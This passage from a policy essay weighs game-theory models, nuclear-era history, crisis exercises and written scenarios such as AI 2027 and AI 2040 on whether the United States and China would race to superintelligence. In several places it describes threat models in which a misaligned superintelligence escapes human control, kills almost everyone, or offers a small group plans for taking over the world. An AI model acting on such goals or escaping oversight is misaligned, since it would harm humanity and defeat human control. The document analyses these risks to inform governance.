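If the countries are evenly matched and chance plays a small part, a country that races while its rival pauses raises its probability of winning from 50% to about 82%. The formulas then give two thresholds for C.

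| Evenly matched countries | Mutual pause is stable if C is at least | A country pauses even if its rival races if C is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Loser still gets 30% of the prize | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes everything, but with twice the uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |

If the winner takes everything, a mutual pause is stable once losing control is 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Once it is 8.9 times as bad, a country should pause even if others do not. Roussel and colleagues call the range below both thresholds Preemption, the range between them Trust and the range above them Safe Harmony. These roughly match the three games in the table at the start of this section. More uncertainty lowers both thresholds because a country that races can be less confident of winning.

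Their fourth situation, Subversion, arises when one country is well ahead. Suppose the frontrunner would have a 95% chance of winning if both countries made the same choice. It can reasonably pause whatever the laggard does. But the laggard has only a 5% chance of winning if both pause, and 19% if it races while the frontrunner pauses. It will pause only if losing control is at least 3.9 times as bad as a safe win is good, compared with 1.6 times for evenly matched countries. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar pattern.

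In this model, a long lead makes the United States more willing to pause but China less willing, which counts against Anthropic's view that talks with China will go best when the United States is far ahead. Guaranteeing the loser half the prize would help a great deal, lowering the laggard's threshold from 3.9 to about 1.5. Amodei's offer to share the benefits of AI could therefore do more for an agreement than a longer lead would, if Beijing believed it.

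An important weakness of the model is that the probabilities of winning and losing always add up to one, so even when both countries pause, one of them eventually builds superintelligence and wins. A pause in the model is therefore more like slow and careful development than a prohibition. A laggard might find a lasting prohibition easier to accept, because it would stop the frontrunner from winning.

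Roussel and colleagues also argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, and cite opinion polls, experts' warnings and the government AI safety institutes created since 2023. These are good evidence that people worry about AI more than they did, but much weaker evidence about C, which depends on how heavily leaders weigh a catastrophe against victory over a rival.

### Why the models disagree

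Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, published by the law and security forum Just Security, argue that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each state. With the illustrative payoffs above, this is true in the harmony game, true in the stag hunt if each state trusts the other enough, and false in the prisoner's dilemma. Root's simplest game therefore contradicts their conclusion, but the version with shared dangers can support it.

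The models disagree partly because they treat the danger differently when a rival races anyway. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, the shared harm is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. A country that expects its rival to accelerate will suffer that harm whatever it does, so it may as well accelerate too. Their model can never produce a harmony game. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further, finding that the size of the catastrophe has no effect on the decision to deploy or delay, and that a higher risk widens the "suicide region", the conditions under which rational players race even though they expect to lose by it. If so, dividing the prize more evenly could reduce racing, but making leaders more afraid of catastrophe would not.

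Roussel and colleagues find that fear does help, because a country that pauses may still win and would then cause no catastrophe. In the harmony game above, a country that holds back halves the risk. Whether a country can reduce the danger by stopping alone is partly a technical question. Stopping achieves little if one misaligned superintelligence is enough to destroy everyone and the rival is certain to build it, but it achieves more if each additional project adds a separate risk or rushes the others.

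Models also differ in the choices they allow. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* can choose how careful to be, but they cannot agree to build nothing, so the model cannot show whether a halt would last.

The prize and the penalty matter at least as much. In one version of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, it is an equilibrium for both developers to be careful only when the maximum risk reaches about 51.5%. A careless developer competing against a careful one earns 121.6 if it avoids disaster, compared with 59 if both are careful, and if disaster strikes, it loses only those earnings. In the LessWrong post, the threshold is 1% for someone who thinks a disaster would be 99 times as bad as winning would be good. This threshold is so much lower mainly because the post's model treats disaster as far worse than losing the prize.

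### Payoffs and beliefs

Nobody can measure these payoffs, so two advisers could accept the same equations and the same 15% risk and still give opposite advice. One might think losing control would be twice as bad as a safe win is good, while the other thinks it would be half as bad. If the countries are evenly matched and the winner takes everything, the threshold for this ratio is 1.6, so the first adviser would seek a mutual pause and the second would race.

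It is also unclear whose payoffs should count. Roussel and colleagues note that an American governing party must win an election every four years, which may push it towards choices that are bad for the country in the long run. A commenter on the LessWrong post points out that superintelligence could let an individual leader live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. Such a leader might accept a risk that most citizens would refuse.

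Most of the models also assume that both countries see the same risks. Changing the illustrative table shows why this assumption matters. Suppose American leaders believe the risks are 10% if one country races and 30% if both do, while Chinese leaders believe they are 30% and 50%. The Americans think they are in a prisoner's dilemma and race. The Chinese would hold back if the Americans did, but they can see that the Americans won't, so they race as well. The Americans expect a payoff of 5 and the Chinese expect minus 25. Persuading only one government of the danger would not stop this race.

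Even if the two governments agreed about the danger, they could still race because neither knew that the other agreed. Rendall and colleagues find that only Washington appears to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. If Chinese leaders take that talk at face value, they have less reason to expect American restraint. In the stag hunt, they will race once they think the chance of American restraint is below one in three.

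## What the Manhattan Project and the early nuclear rivalry show

The first years of the nuclear age provide examples of what leaders believe about a rival and what they do with a lead, which equations cannot settle. An OpenAI paper on international security suggests that the start of the Cold War may be the closest historical parallel to the rise of AI.

The early nuclear period offers limited evidence because it provides only a few examples, which involve the same governments and often the same people. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) treats the period as roughly one observation, since a single large shock could have changed how it ended. One observation is too few to calculate how often monopolies last or races end in war. But one counterexample can refute a claim that something always happens, and the records show in detail how officials made decisions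 with poor information. Zaidi and Dafoe think those details are better evidence than the final outcome.

### The Manhattan Project as a model

President Franklin Roosevelt approved an atomic bomb programme in October 1941, and the first bomb exploded in a test in July 1945. Nobody knew at the start which way of making the explosive material would work, so General Leslie Groves, who took charge in September 1942, paid for several at once. The project employed about 130,000 people at its peak and used about 0.4% of American GDP in its most expensive year. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) puts the equivalent today at $100 billion a year. Even at that speed, the bomb came too late for its original purpose, because Germany had surrendered two months before the test.

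The Manhattan Project was also an allied effort. Britain had started work on a bomb first, but it had more urgent uses for its resources and moved its experts into the American project as a junior partner. In 1943 the two countries agreed that neither would use atomic weapons without the other's consent. They also divided the uranium ore of the Belgian Congo equally. According to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, by 1947 the United States wanted more of the ore and an end to the British veto, and in December Britain agreed to both in return for technical help with peaceful uses of atomic energy. Britain then built its own bomb.

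Britain's experience is a discouraging precedent for the smaller members of an allied AI project. Britain had a formal veto and a claim on an essential material, and it lost both in less than five years. MacAskill's plan relies on similar safeguards, in the form of votes and chipmaking equipment. However, the wartime agreement was secret, and Congress had never approved it. A public treaty might last longer, and it would be harder to take away data centres on an ally's own territory than to withdraw a promise.

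The Manhattan Project's secrecy worked badly against the Soviet Union, the country that mattered most afterwards. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, writes that the secrecy was mainly meant to keep the Germans from learning about the bomb. The Soviet Union, then an ally, had several spies inside the project. One of them, the German-born physicist Klaus Fuchs, had come with the British team, so working with an ally's experts exposed the project to that ally's security failures. The first Soviet bomb closely copied an American design, and the spying probably saved the Soviets a year or two.

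### What the United States gained from its monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949. This period is the closest there has been to a test of the idea that a large technological lead lets a country dictate terms.

| What the United States wanted | What happened |
|---|---|
| Soviet concessions in the peace talks of September 1945 | Secretary of State James Byrnes joked about pulling an atomic bomb out of his pocket. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked back and conceded nothing |
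| International control of atomic energy on American terms | The Soviet Union refused in 1946 |
| An end to Soviet expansion in Europe | Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948 |
| Continued access to West Berlin during the Soviet blockade of 1948–49 | The United States flew in supplies and sent bombers to England, and the Soviet Union lifted the blockade after 11 months |
| British agreement to give up the veto on using the bomb | Britain agreed in December 1947 |

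The clearest concession came from an ally that depended on American help for many other reasons. The bomb may also have prevented a Soviet attack on western Europe. That would have been an enormous benefit, but nobody can tell whether Stalin would have attacked without it.

The monopoly was weaker than it sounds, because the United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later, while the Soviet army was strong enough to threaten western Europe. A supporter of racing could fairly object that a superintelligence would give its owner far more options. Still, the case shows that sole possession of the most powerful weapon in the world is not enough to make a rival obey. The owner must also be willing to use the weapon, and the rival must believe that the owner would.

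Some people wanted to use the American nuclear monopoly while it lasted. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control, and John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, favoured an early attack. In 1950, after the monopoly had ended, the American air force suspended General Orvil Anderson for saying publicly that it could destroy the Soviet bomb sites within a week. Burdette and Demelash expect a state to be more tempted to attack when it has a monopoly to protect, but President Harry Truman's government rejected preventive war. It may have felt less pressure to attack because it expected the monopoly to last longer than it did. American intelligence thought mid-1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb, almost four years after the actual date.

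The monopoly also encouraged the Soviet Union to build its own bomb. Stalin saw the bombing of Hiroshima as a move against his country and sped up the Soviet project. When the Soviet test succeeded, the German scientist Otto Hahn called it good news, because he thought there would be no war if both sides had the bomb. American Heritage's *1949 Fifty Years Ago* contrasts his reaction with that of the American physicist Harold Urey, who thought two countries with the bomb were much worse than one. Truman responded to the test by ordering work on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb in January 1950.

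### The Baruch Plan

The United States also considered giving up its nuclear monopoly. In March 1946 an official committee proposed an international Atomic Development Authority, in a report written mainly by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. The authority would own the world's uranium and thorium mines, oversee nuclear plants, inspect countries for secret weapons programmes and license peaceful uses. It would also do advanced nuclear research itself because, as *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) explains, inspectors who knew less than the people they inspected might not recognise a threat.

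Truman chose the elder statesman Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations in June. Baruch added penalties that no country could veto, and under his version the United States would start destroying its bombs only after the system was in place. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that every country destroy its atomic weapons first, within three months. His plan included no inspections to check that they had done so.

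Each government wanted the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors and give up its veto while the United States still had the bomb. Gromyko proposed that the United States disarm without knowing whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb, which it was. An agreement to slow down AI could fail in the same way if China had to open its data centres before the United States accepted any limits, or if the United States had to stop before it could inspect China.

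Oppenheimer later called the American offer "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement", but better terms might not have saved it. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that its failure was overdetermined, meaning it had more than enough causes. The two governments distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world, and some American supporters of the plan were not sincere. Yet Zaidi and Dafoe also find it significant that a government with a nuclear monopoly seriously considered giving it up.

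The episode counts against Anthropic's expectation that talks with China will go best when the United States is far ahead. In 1946 the United States was about as far ahead as it could be, and the Soviet Union preferred to catch up. This fits Roussel and colleagues' finding that a country far behind has less reason to accept a pause. The two countries first signed a treaty limiting their nuclear arsenals in 1972, when each could already destroy the other. One failed negotiation with Stalin can't show how Beijing would behave, but Anthropic has no comparable historical success to cite.

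The plan also had a technical weakness, because it relied on uranium being rare enough for one agency to control, and by the 1950s prospectors had found much more of it. Today's plans for controlling AI often rely on the scarcity of advanced chips in the same way. These chips are scarce because they are extremely hard to make, so controlling them may work for longer, but not if China learns to make them or developers learn to manage with fewer.

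### Racing against a rival who was not racing

Haydn Belfield, a researcher on global catastrophic risks, argues that some of the cleverest people of two generations pushed the United States into races that did not exist. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) gives a short version of the argument.

Many of the scientists who called for an American bomb, including Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard, feared that Hitler would get one first. But in June 1942 the German leadership decided against a large project, because a bomb would take three or four years and the army needed the materials and workers sooner. Japan and the Soviet Union also had no serious programme during the war. The American project therefore deterred nobody from building a bomb, and it gave the Soviet Union secrets to steal.

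In the late 1950s many American experts believed in a "missile gap" favoring the Soviet Union, which had tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile in August 1957 and launched the first satellite that October. American intelligence expected the Soviets to have several hundred missiles within a few years, perhaps enough to destroy the American bomber force in a surprise attack. In 1961 a new estimate put the number of Soviet missiles at four, compared with about 40 American ones. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had been bluffing when he boasted of producing missiles like sausages. Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst who had worked on the problem, later called his part in it the greatest mistake of his life.

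Belfield fears that AI experts could make the same mistake about China. They might support a rushed national project if they thought China had even a 10% chance of reaching AGI first, even though China might not be trying to.

#### What people knew at the time

The fear of a German bomb was reasonable at first. German scientists had discovered nuclear fission, and their government had started uranium research early and controlled a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, a material useful for reactors. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018), a popular account, reports that by summer 1942 British intelligence knew the plant was sending its heavy water to only two addresses, at least one of them purely academic. That suggested experiments rather than an industrial programme, but it was weak evidence for a decision that could have lost the war. Belfield himself thinks the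 scientists were right to support the project in 1942.

His case is much stronger for the last year of the war. In November 1944 a team Groves had sent to Europe captured German papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left the project when he learned that there was no German programme to deter. Klare (2025) recounts that the project's leaders sped up the work after Germany surrendered. By then the United States had another enemy to use the bomb against, and thousands of people wanted to finish what they had started. A government that began an AI project out of fear of China might find it just as hard to stop after learning that China was not racing.

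The evidence for the missile gap was worse. The predictions were largely about what Soviet factories could produce, and the American army and navy disputed them at the time. But Belfield probably overstates the damage when he suggests that this mistake brought long-range missiles forward by about five years. The Soviet Union had already tested one, and the United States had given its own missile top priority in 1955, before anyone spoke of a gap. The false alarm better explains the number of missiles the United States built than its decision to build them.

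#### The cost of being wrong the other way

If the United States had held back in 1942 and Germany had built the bomb, Hitler might have won the war. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let p be the chance that a rival will get the weapon first unless the country sprints, L the harm if that happens, and C the harm done by a sprint that turns out to be unnecessary. If sprinting would reliably prevent the loss, a country should sprint when:

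p > C / (C + L)

If losing to Germany was 20 times as bad as an unnecessary project, a 4.8% chance of losing was enough to justify starting. For AI, the harm from an unnecessary sprint could include losing control of a superintelligence. If that makes an unnecessary sprint half as bad as losing the race, the chance has to be above 33%, and Belfield's worried experts, who put it at 10%, should not support the project. The comparison with 1942 therefore can't settle the matter for someone who thinks racing to superintelligence is very dangerous.

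Countries also had protections other than a sprint. The Allies attacked the Norwegian heavy-water plant. When the United States feared a missile gap, it could make its bombers harder to destroy on the ground and look for the suspected Soviet missiles from above. Both measures were useful whether or not the gap was real.

Belfield chose his two cases because they were mistakes, so they can't show how common such mistakes are. The United States made the opposite error about the first Soviet bomb. The hydrogen bomb is another counterexample, because Soviet scientists were already working on one when Truman decided to build it. Another of Belfield's examples shows that restraint does not always reassure a rival who cannot check it. President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, but the Soviet Union assumed that the Americans were cheating and built the largest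 such programme in history.

Belfield's practical advice still holds despite these objections. Before starting a sprint, a government should find out whether its rival has started one, for instance by tracking its chips, its spending and whether its leading researchers have stopped publishing. It should also be suspicious of the estimate when secrecy prevents experts from challenging it. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, makes the same comparison and argues that people who think a slower American pace would let China win misread Beijing's capabilities. The National Interest (2025) instead argues that China is applying the lessons of the Manhattan Project while Washington misreads them. Anyone can test the models that Chinese companies release, which makes a rival's capabilities somewhat easier to check than they were in 1958, but such tests reveal little about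 secret projects or the Chinese government's intentions.

### Nuclear comparisons and the Apollo alternative

Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, a few months after the American commission's call for a national AGI programme. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, published by the security magazine War on the Rocks, Gibbons (2026) argues that such comparisons are misdirecting AI policy. She thinks people have paid too little attention to what the comparisons imply about who makes the decisions, how safety works, and what it means to call AI a Manhattan Project.

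Gibbons compares an American president's power to order a nuclear launch alone with the power of an AI company's head to decide, almost alone, to release a model that could eventually harm millions of people. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree. But Gibbons sees no nuclear equivalent to releasing a model, because a president chooses a missile's target, while a company gives its model to a vast number of users, some of whom may use it to attack infrastructure or make a biological weapon. Gibbons wants the American government to have more time to deal with these threats, and a race would take that time away.

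Chessen and Martell, the former American officials who wrote the Lawfare article, want a national effort modelled on the Apollo programme rather than the Manhattan Project. Apollo cost about the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project in its peak years, but it was public and led by civilians, and it produced technology with many uses. They warn that a secret military project would make people distrust AI, much as the association with weapons made them distrust nuclear power. It could also provoke a militarised race with China, which is very good at quickly building power stations and other huge projects.

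The proposed Apollo-style programme would help ordinary businesses use AI and fund education, medicine, electricity, data and safety research. It would also fund approaches to AI that companies neglect, in case China found a better one. The government would present all this as peaceful science and use diplomacy to avoid escalation.

Most of these ideas do not require one organisation to train the most advanced models, so the Apollo model fits a coalition of companies better than a merger. It offers less reassurance about racing, because Apollo was a race against the Soviet Union. Openness was also less risky for Apollo, since helping a rival reach the Moon was less dangerous than helping one build superintelligence might be. Chessen and Martell reject the idea that AGI would be a "wonder weapon" whose existence alone brings a decisive advantage. Readers who disagree with them on this will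 probably find their model too open.

### How AI differs from the bomb

Five differences limit what the nuclear cases can show about AI.

| | The atomic bomb in the 1940s | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Governments paid for it and controlled it | Private companies build it with investors' money |
| Civilian use | Almost none at first | Already widespread |
| Copying | A rival needed uranium, reactors and factories | A rival can steal a finished model or train its own on the model's answers |
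| Finish | A successful test | No agreed point at which anyone has won |
| Obedience | A bomb has no goals of its own | A model may pursue goals that its owner never intended |

Private ownership makes a race harder to stop. Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, repeats a colleague's remark that closing the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. Closing the leading AI companies might crash it, and their shareholders and lenders would resist. A government that depended on the growth these companies brought would hesitate to close them. Civilian use of AI also makes a race harder to stop, because a ban or a military monopoly would take away something people already rely on.

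A lead in AI is less secure than the American nuclear monopoly was because models can be copied. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union valuable drawings, but its engineers still had to produce plutonium. A spy who stole a model's weights would deliver a finished product, and the recipient would need only enough chips to run it. Distillation helps rivals less because it does not bring them right up to the frontier, as a participant noted in Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*. But even a model some way behind the frontier can be dangerous once it passes certain levels of capability.

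An AI race could last longer than the nuclear one because it has no clear finish. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that a country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can reliably retaliate after an attack, whereas AI has no obvious level at which more capability stops being useful. The superpowers could eventually agree to limits because both had enough weapons, but two countries with advanced AI might never feel that they had enough capability unless they came to fear the technology more than each other.

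The Manhattan Project offers only a faint parallel to the question of whether a superintelligence would obey its developers. Some of the project's physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. They calculated how much energy the reaction would produce and how quickly it would lose heat, and concluded before testing the bomb that the reaction could not sustain itself. They could do this because they understood the physics. Nobody has a comparable theory of what a superintelligence would want, so a government close to building one could not calculate beforehand whether it would obey.

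## What crisis exercises and written scenarios show

Officials deciding whether to go ahead with a superintelligence might have only days to choose and no theory for predicting whether it would obey. Several groups have asked people to practise such decisions.

In a tabletop exercise, a facilitator describes a crisis, gives each player a role and asks what they would do. The facilitator then announces what happens next, and the players decide again. A written scenario also moves from one event to the next, but its authors make the decisions for every side. A forecaster gives the probability of an event without narrating how it would happen.

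An exercise can reveal overlooked options and missing information, but not how likely an event is. If six out of ten groups vote to attack China, that does not mean there is a 60% chance that a real government would attack, because the organisers chose the crisis and the groups are not a random sample of governments.

### RAND's Two Moonshots

RAND runs two-hour "Day After AGI" exercises in which players act as the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. One plays the national security adviser and leads the discussion, staff present options, and the group recommends a course of action. RAND's Rich Girven says the aim is preparedness rather than prediction. He counts 52 runs of nine scenarios, in which policymakers, researchers, technologists and business leaders have played for a combined 1,400 hours or more. At two hours a run, that is about 13 players each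 time.

In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on six runs of Two Moonshots, a scenario about national projects. At that average, the runs would have involved about 80 people. In the first turn, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has passed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI and asks for direct government support.

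The players had to advise the president without knowing whether China's schedule was realistic, whether the American company really had AGI, or whether reaching AGI first would bring a lasting advantage. They wanted the government to be able to answer such questions quickly. They also wanted it to have an agreed way of working with AI companies before a crisis, so that the government and the companies could cooperate more closely as the technology became more powerful.

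Much of the help players discussed for American companies fell well short of a merger. They often favoured investment and looser energy regulations, and some suggested giving laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. Players also discussed ways to hold back China's programme, and an understanding with Beijing that might reduce the United States' advantage.

Players' recommendations depended largely on what they already believed. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about AI itself wanted to speed up American work or slow down Chinese work, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the lead for a deal. Players who thought AGI would give the first country a lasting advantage wanted such aggressive action that the government would have had to bypass its normal procedures. They disagreed despite having the same briefing, so a real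 crisis might not settle the argument between people who want to race and people who want to negotiate.

In its main findings, RAND neither endorses nor rejects an American project to match China's, but the scenario suggests how Washington could drift into one. Once the government had given a company money, electricity and classified data, it would have good reason to demand control over what the company did with them.

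The scenario also assumes that China is racing, which Rendall and colleagues doubt. Everyone plays an American official, so nobody can respond to an American crash programme as Beijing might. If the intelligence in Two Moonshots had been as disputed as the estimates behind the missile gap, the players might have been more cautious.

Later exercises in the series have covered other dangers. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen et al., 2026) describes ten runs in which 119 officials, analysts and other experts dealt with a pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus. A government that had concentrated on beating China to AGI would still have to deal with an emergency like this.

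### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge developed Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams compete. Two teams usually represent the American and Chinese governments, and two represent technology companies. Each turn covers two years, and in it a team chooses two policy actions and divides its research effort among projects. It can keep its moves secret. The facilitator then decides what happens, often by rolling dice. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

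The games usually turned into a race. American and Chinese companies sided with their own governments. Companies spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was, but often neglected it themselves. In almost every game, when a team was about to release the most advanced AI, roughly equivalent to AGI, the facilitator explicitly offered the team a chance to delay because of safety concerns, but no team ever accepted.

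The leading team's position was not very secure. Teams often stole each other's model weights or research secrets, and several teams often developed the most advanced AI in the same final turn. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from releasing its AI. A few games ended in the use of nuclear weapons. In about a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan and seized its chip factories, which slowed AI development but did not stop it.

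Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop AI jointly. When one did, the facilitator privately asked each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one cheated. Cheating was harder if the parties had put more effort into verification. Rushed agreements near the end often broke down and led to cyberattacks or war. In the games that went best, the parties had usually spent years building trust beforehand.

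The results offer some support for a merger. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that nationalising companies did the most to solve the coordination problem, especially alongside an international agreement. When both governments took a hands-off approach, Western companies tended to get ahead of Chinese ones, but they often neglected safety, and China sometimes responded with force. American players rarely managed full nationalisation and usually settled for a partnership in which the companies kept the final decision about releasing their AI, so the government had less control than it would over a true national project.

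Running the games made the three facilitators much more worried about war. It also made them more willing to accept a Chinese victory, provided that an agreement protected the independence of Western countries, because they thought even a loss on those terms was far better than a catastrophe. They now consider it critical that any such agreement protects both democratic and authoritarian governments, since otherwise the side that is behind may see the leader's AI as a threat to its existence. This counts against the part of Amodei's early strategy that would have isolated autocracies until they gave in. But the facilitators admit that they do not know what would stop the winner from breaking its promise.

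### How the rules and the players affected the results

Some of these results follow partly from the way the researchers designed the game.

| What tended to happen | Rule that made it more likely |
|---|---|
| Governments reacted too late | New AI creates social problems for governments to deal with, and each team has only two policy actions a turn |
| China nationalised companies more easily | American attempts have to pass extra checks, which represent opposition from Congress or the courts |
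| Good endings depended on luck | Each team that builds the most advanced AI rolls dice for safety, and one failure spoils the ending for everyone |
| American policy changed suddenly | Dice help to decide an American election every two turns |

The games therefore aren't evidence that China would find it easier to merge its companies, because the designers assumed it would. The facilitators also had to judge whether an attempt at nationalisation succeeded, and they did not all judge the same way.

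The players were also an unusual group. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked on AI or its governance or were training to. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk. Most players came from Europe or the United States, and no group met in China. The players generally portrayed the Chinese government as at least as careful as the American one. This is evidence of what Westerners interested in AI safety think about China, but it is a very weak guide to how that government would behave.

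The players knew and cared about AI safety, but they never delayed a release when the facilitator offered them the chance, so less worried people probably would not have delayed either. However, the offer came at the end of the game, when the game-theory models predict less restraint, and a real leader, unlike the players, would have to live with the result.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it and wrote about it, and they completed written records for only 17 of the 43 games. Their findings are best read as the considered impressions of experienced observers, who can describe which kinds of trouble recurred in the game but not how often they would occur outside it.

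### The national project in AI 2027

Written scenarios can cover a longer period than a two-hour exercise allows. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a RAND paper by Pavel, Ke and colleagues, describes eight possible futures. In "The New '90s", centralised development strengthens the United States and leaves other countries behind. In "Cold War 2", decentralised development strengthens its rivals, especially China. These two scenarios make centralisation look attractive, but it could also lead to a cold war if China responded by merging its own projects.

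The best-known scenario is AI 2027, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in April 2025. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In the story, China gathers its best researchers and much of its compute into one project and steals the weights of a leading American model. The American government partners closely with the company that made the model and gains control over important decisions about training and release. Then researchers find signs that the company's newest AI is misaligned, while China is only months behind.

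The story has two endings. In one, the company and the government carry on, and the AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, the government gives the leading company much of its American competitors' compute and brings in outside safety experts. The extra compute lets the project slow down and still stay ahead of China. The researchers solve alignment, but a small committee of officials and company leaders ends up in control of superintelligence.

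The second ending follows the standard argument for a merger, but Kokotajlo and several others still do not regard it as a good outcome. Their 2026 scenario for the AI Futures Project, *AI 2040*, describes the earlier prediction as "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power".

Detailed scenarios are useful for finding gaps in a plan, but the detail also makes them unlikely to come true exactly. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. AI 2027 shows how a national project might come about and where it could go wrong, but a reader who found every step convincing could still greatly overestimate the probability of the whole scenario.

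*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports a forecasting workshop's estimates of how likely a government project is. It combines the forecasts of six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. They considered the first AI that could speed up AI research tenfold, assuming that someone built it in the United States by 2035. A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when to start and stop training and also received the finished model.

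On average, the participants gave a government-led project a 34% chance:

- a consortium of laboratories (14%)
- a single private contractor (9%)
- a government laboratory (4%)
- a company nationalised midway through the work (4%)
- a company legally compelled to build the system (3%)

The participants thus thought a government-led project quite possible but less likely than not, and thought persuasion more likely than force. They gave the armed forces or intelligence agencies a 46% chance of controlling such a project if there were one. They were very uncertain, with an average range of 11% to 61% for the main estimate. Discussion changed their minds very little.

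The answer is uncertain partly because it depends on which past technologies seem most like AI. In the data the organisers gave participants on 35 American innovations, the government had led 78% of the megaprojects but only 23% of the earlier advances in AI. People will expect a government to build superintelligence if they compare it to the atomic bomb, and a company if they compare it to chatbots.

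### Why AI 2040 rejects a lone American lead

*AI 2040* recommends a policy rather than making a prediction, as *AI 2027* did. Its preferred plan, Plan A, is nearly the opposite of the merger in *AI 2027*. The United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Developers publish all their AI research, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and the two countries leave their data centres exposed so that each could destroy the other's. *AI 2040* also considers alternatives, including Plan B, which SmarterX's *The 90-Page Plan to Delay Superintelligent AI Until 2040* describes as an American-led coalition against China.

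The authors doubt that the winner of a race would have much lead or would use it to slow down. They expect humans to lose control of AI if the race continues. If companies did manage to align their AI, a tiny group, or even one person, would control the world's only superintelligences for some months. The AI could offer that group plans, some of which would amount to taking over the world. The authors suspect that company leaders understand this and continue because each expects to use the power more responsibly than a rival or Xi Jinping would.

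Amodei's later proposal to slow down as far as the democratic lead allows is a partial answer, since it shows that a leading company may at least want to use its lead for safety. But even a careful winner would still hold all that power, so someone who fears a dictatorship has a reason to prefer Plan A even if they trust American companies to align their AI.

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a co-author of AI 2027, describes a plan that would let companies continue to build AI but put their data centres under joint supervision. The two governments would take control of the supply of new chips, locate existing ones, and move them to data centres that both countries could inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5% of existing chips. It thinks a country that hid the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with them.

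Both countries would then raise a limit on AI capability at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they would pause once AI systems were about as capable as the best human experts, and these systems would work on alignment inside heavily guarded data centres. Research would be public, but model weights would be kept secret. Once alignment was secure, around 2040, AI systems would take final control of nuclear weapons so that no leader could use them to seize power.

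The argument for expecting China to agree is that it is losing the race, so a guaranteed tie would improve its position. Roussel and colleagues' model gives a similar result. But the United States would have to give up its lead to get that agreement, which supporters of a democratic lead would consider an enormous concession.

It is also unclear who should move first. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that Kokotajlo now favours regulating American companies first and then inviting China to do the same. This would avoid waiting for a treaty, but the United States would have to take the first risk, which neither superpower was willing to do with atomic weapons in 1946.

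### Problems with Plan A

The scenario assumes that American leaders make only good decisions, while other governments behave as they naturally would and even try to cheat. This is a reasonable way to test whether the agreement could survive a dishonest China. The scenario can't show that an American president would propose such an agreement, that Congress would support it, or that the next president would keep it. In Intelligence Rising, American elections often disrupted agreements.

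*Introducing Plan A* considers what happens if the deal lasts too long. It points out that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, broke down over Ukraine, and that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. Better chips and algorithms would also make it easier to train dangerous AI in secret. The plan therefore has a deadline, and it would help much less if alignment took 50 years.

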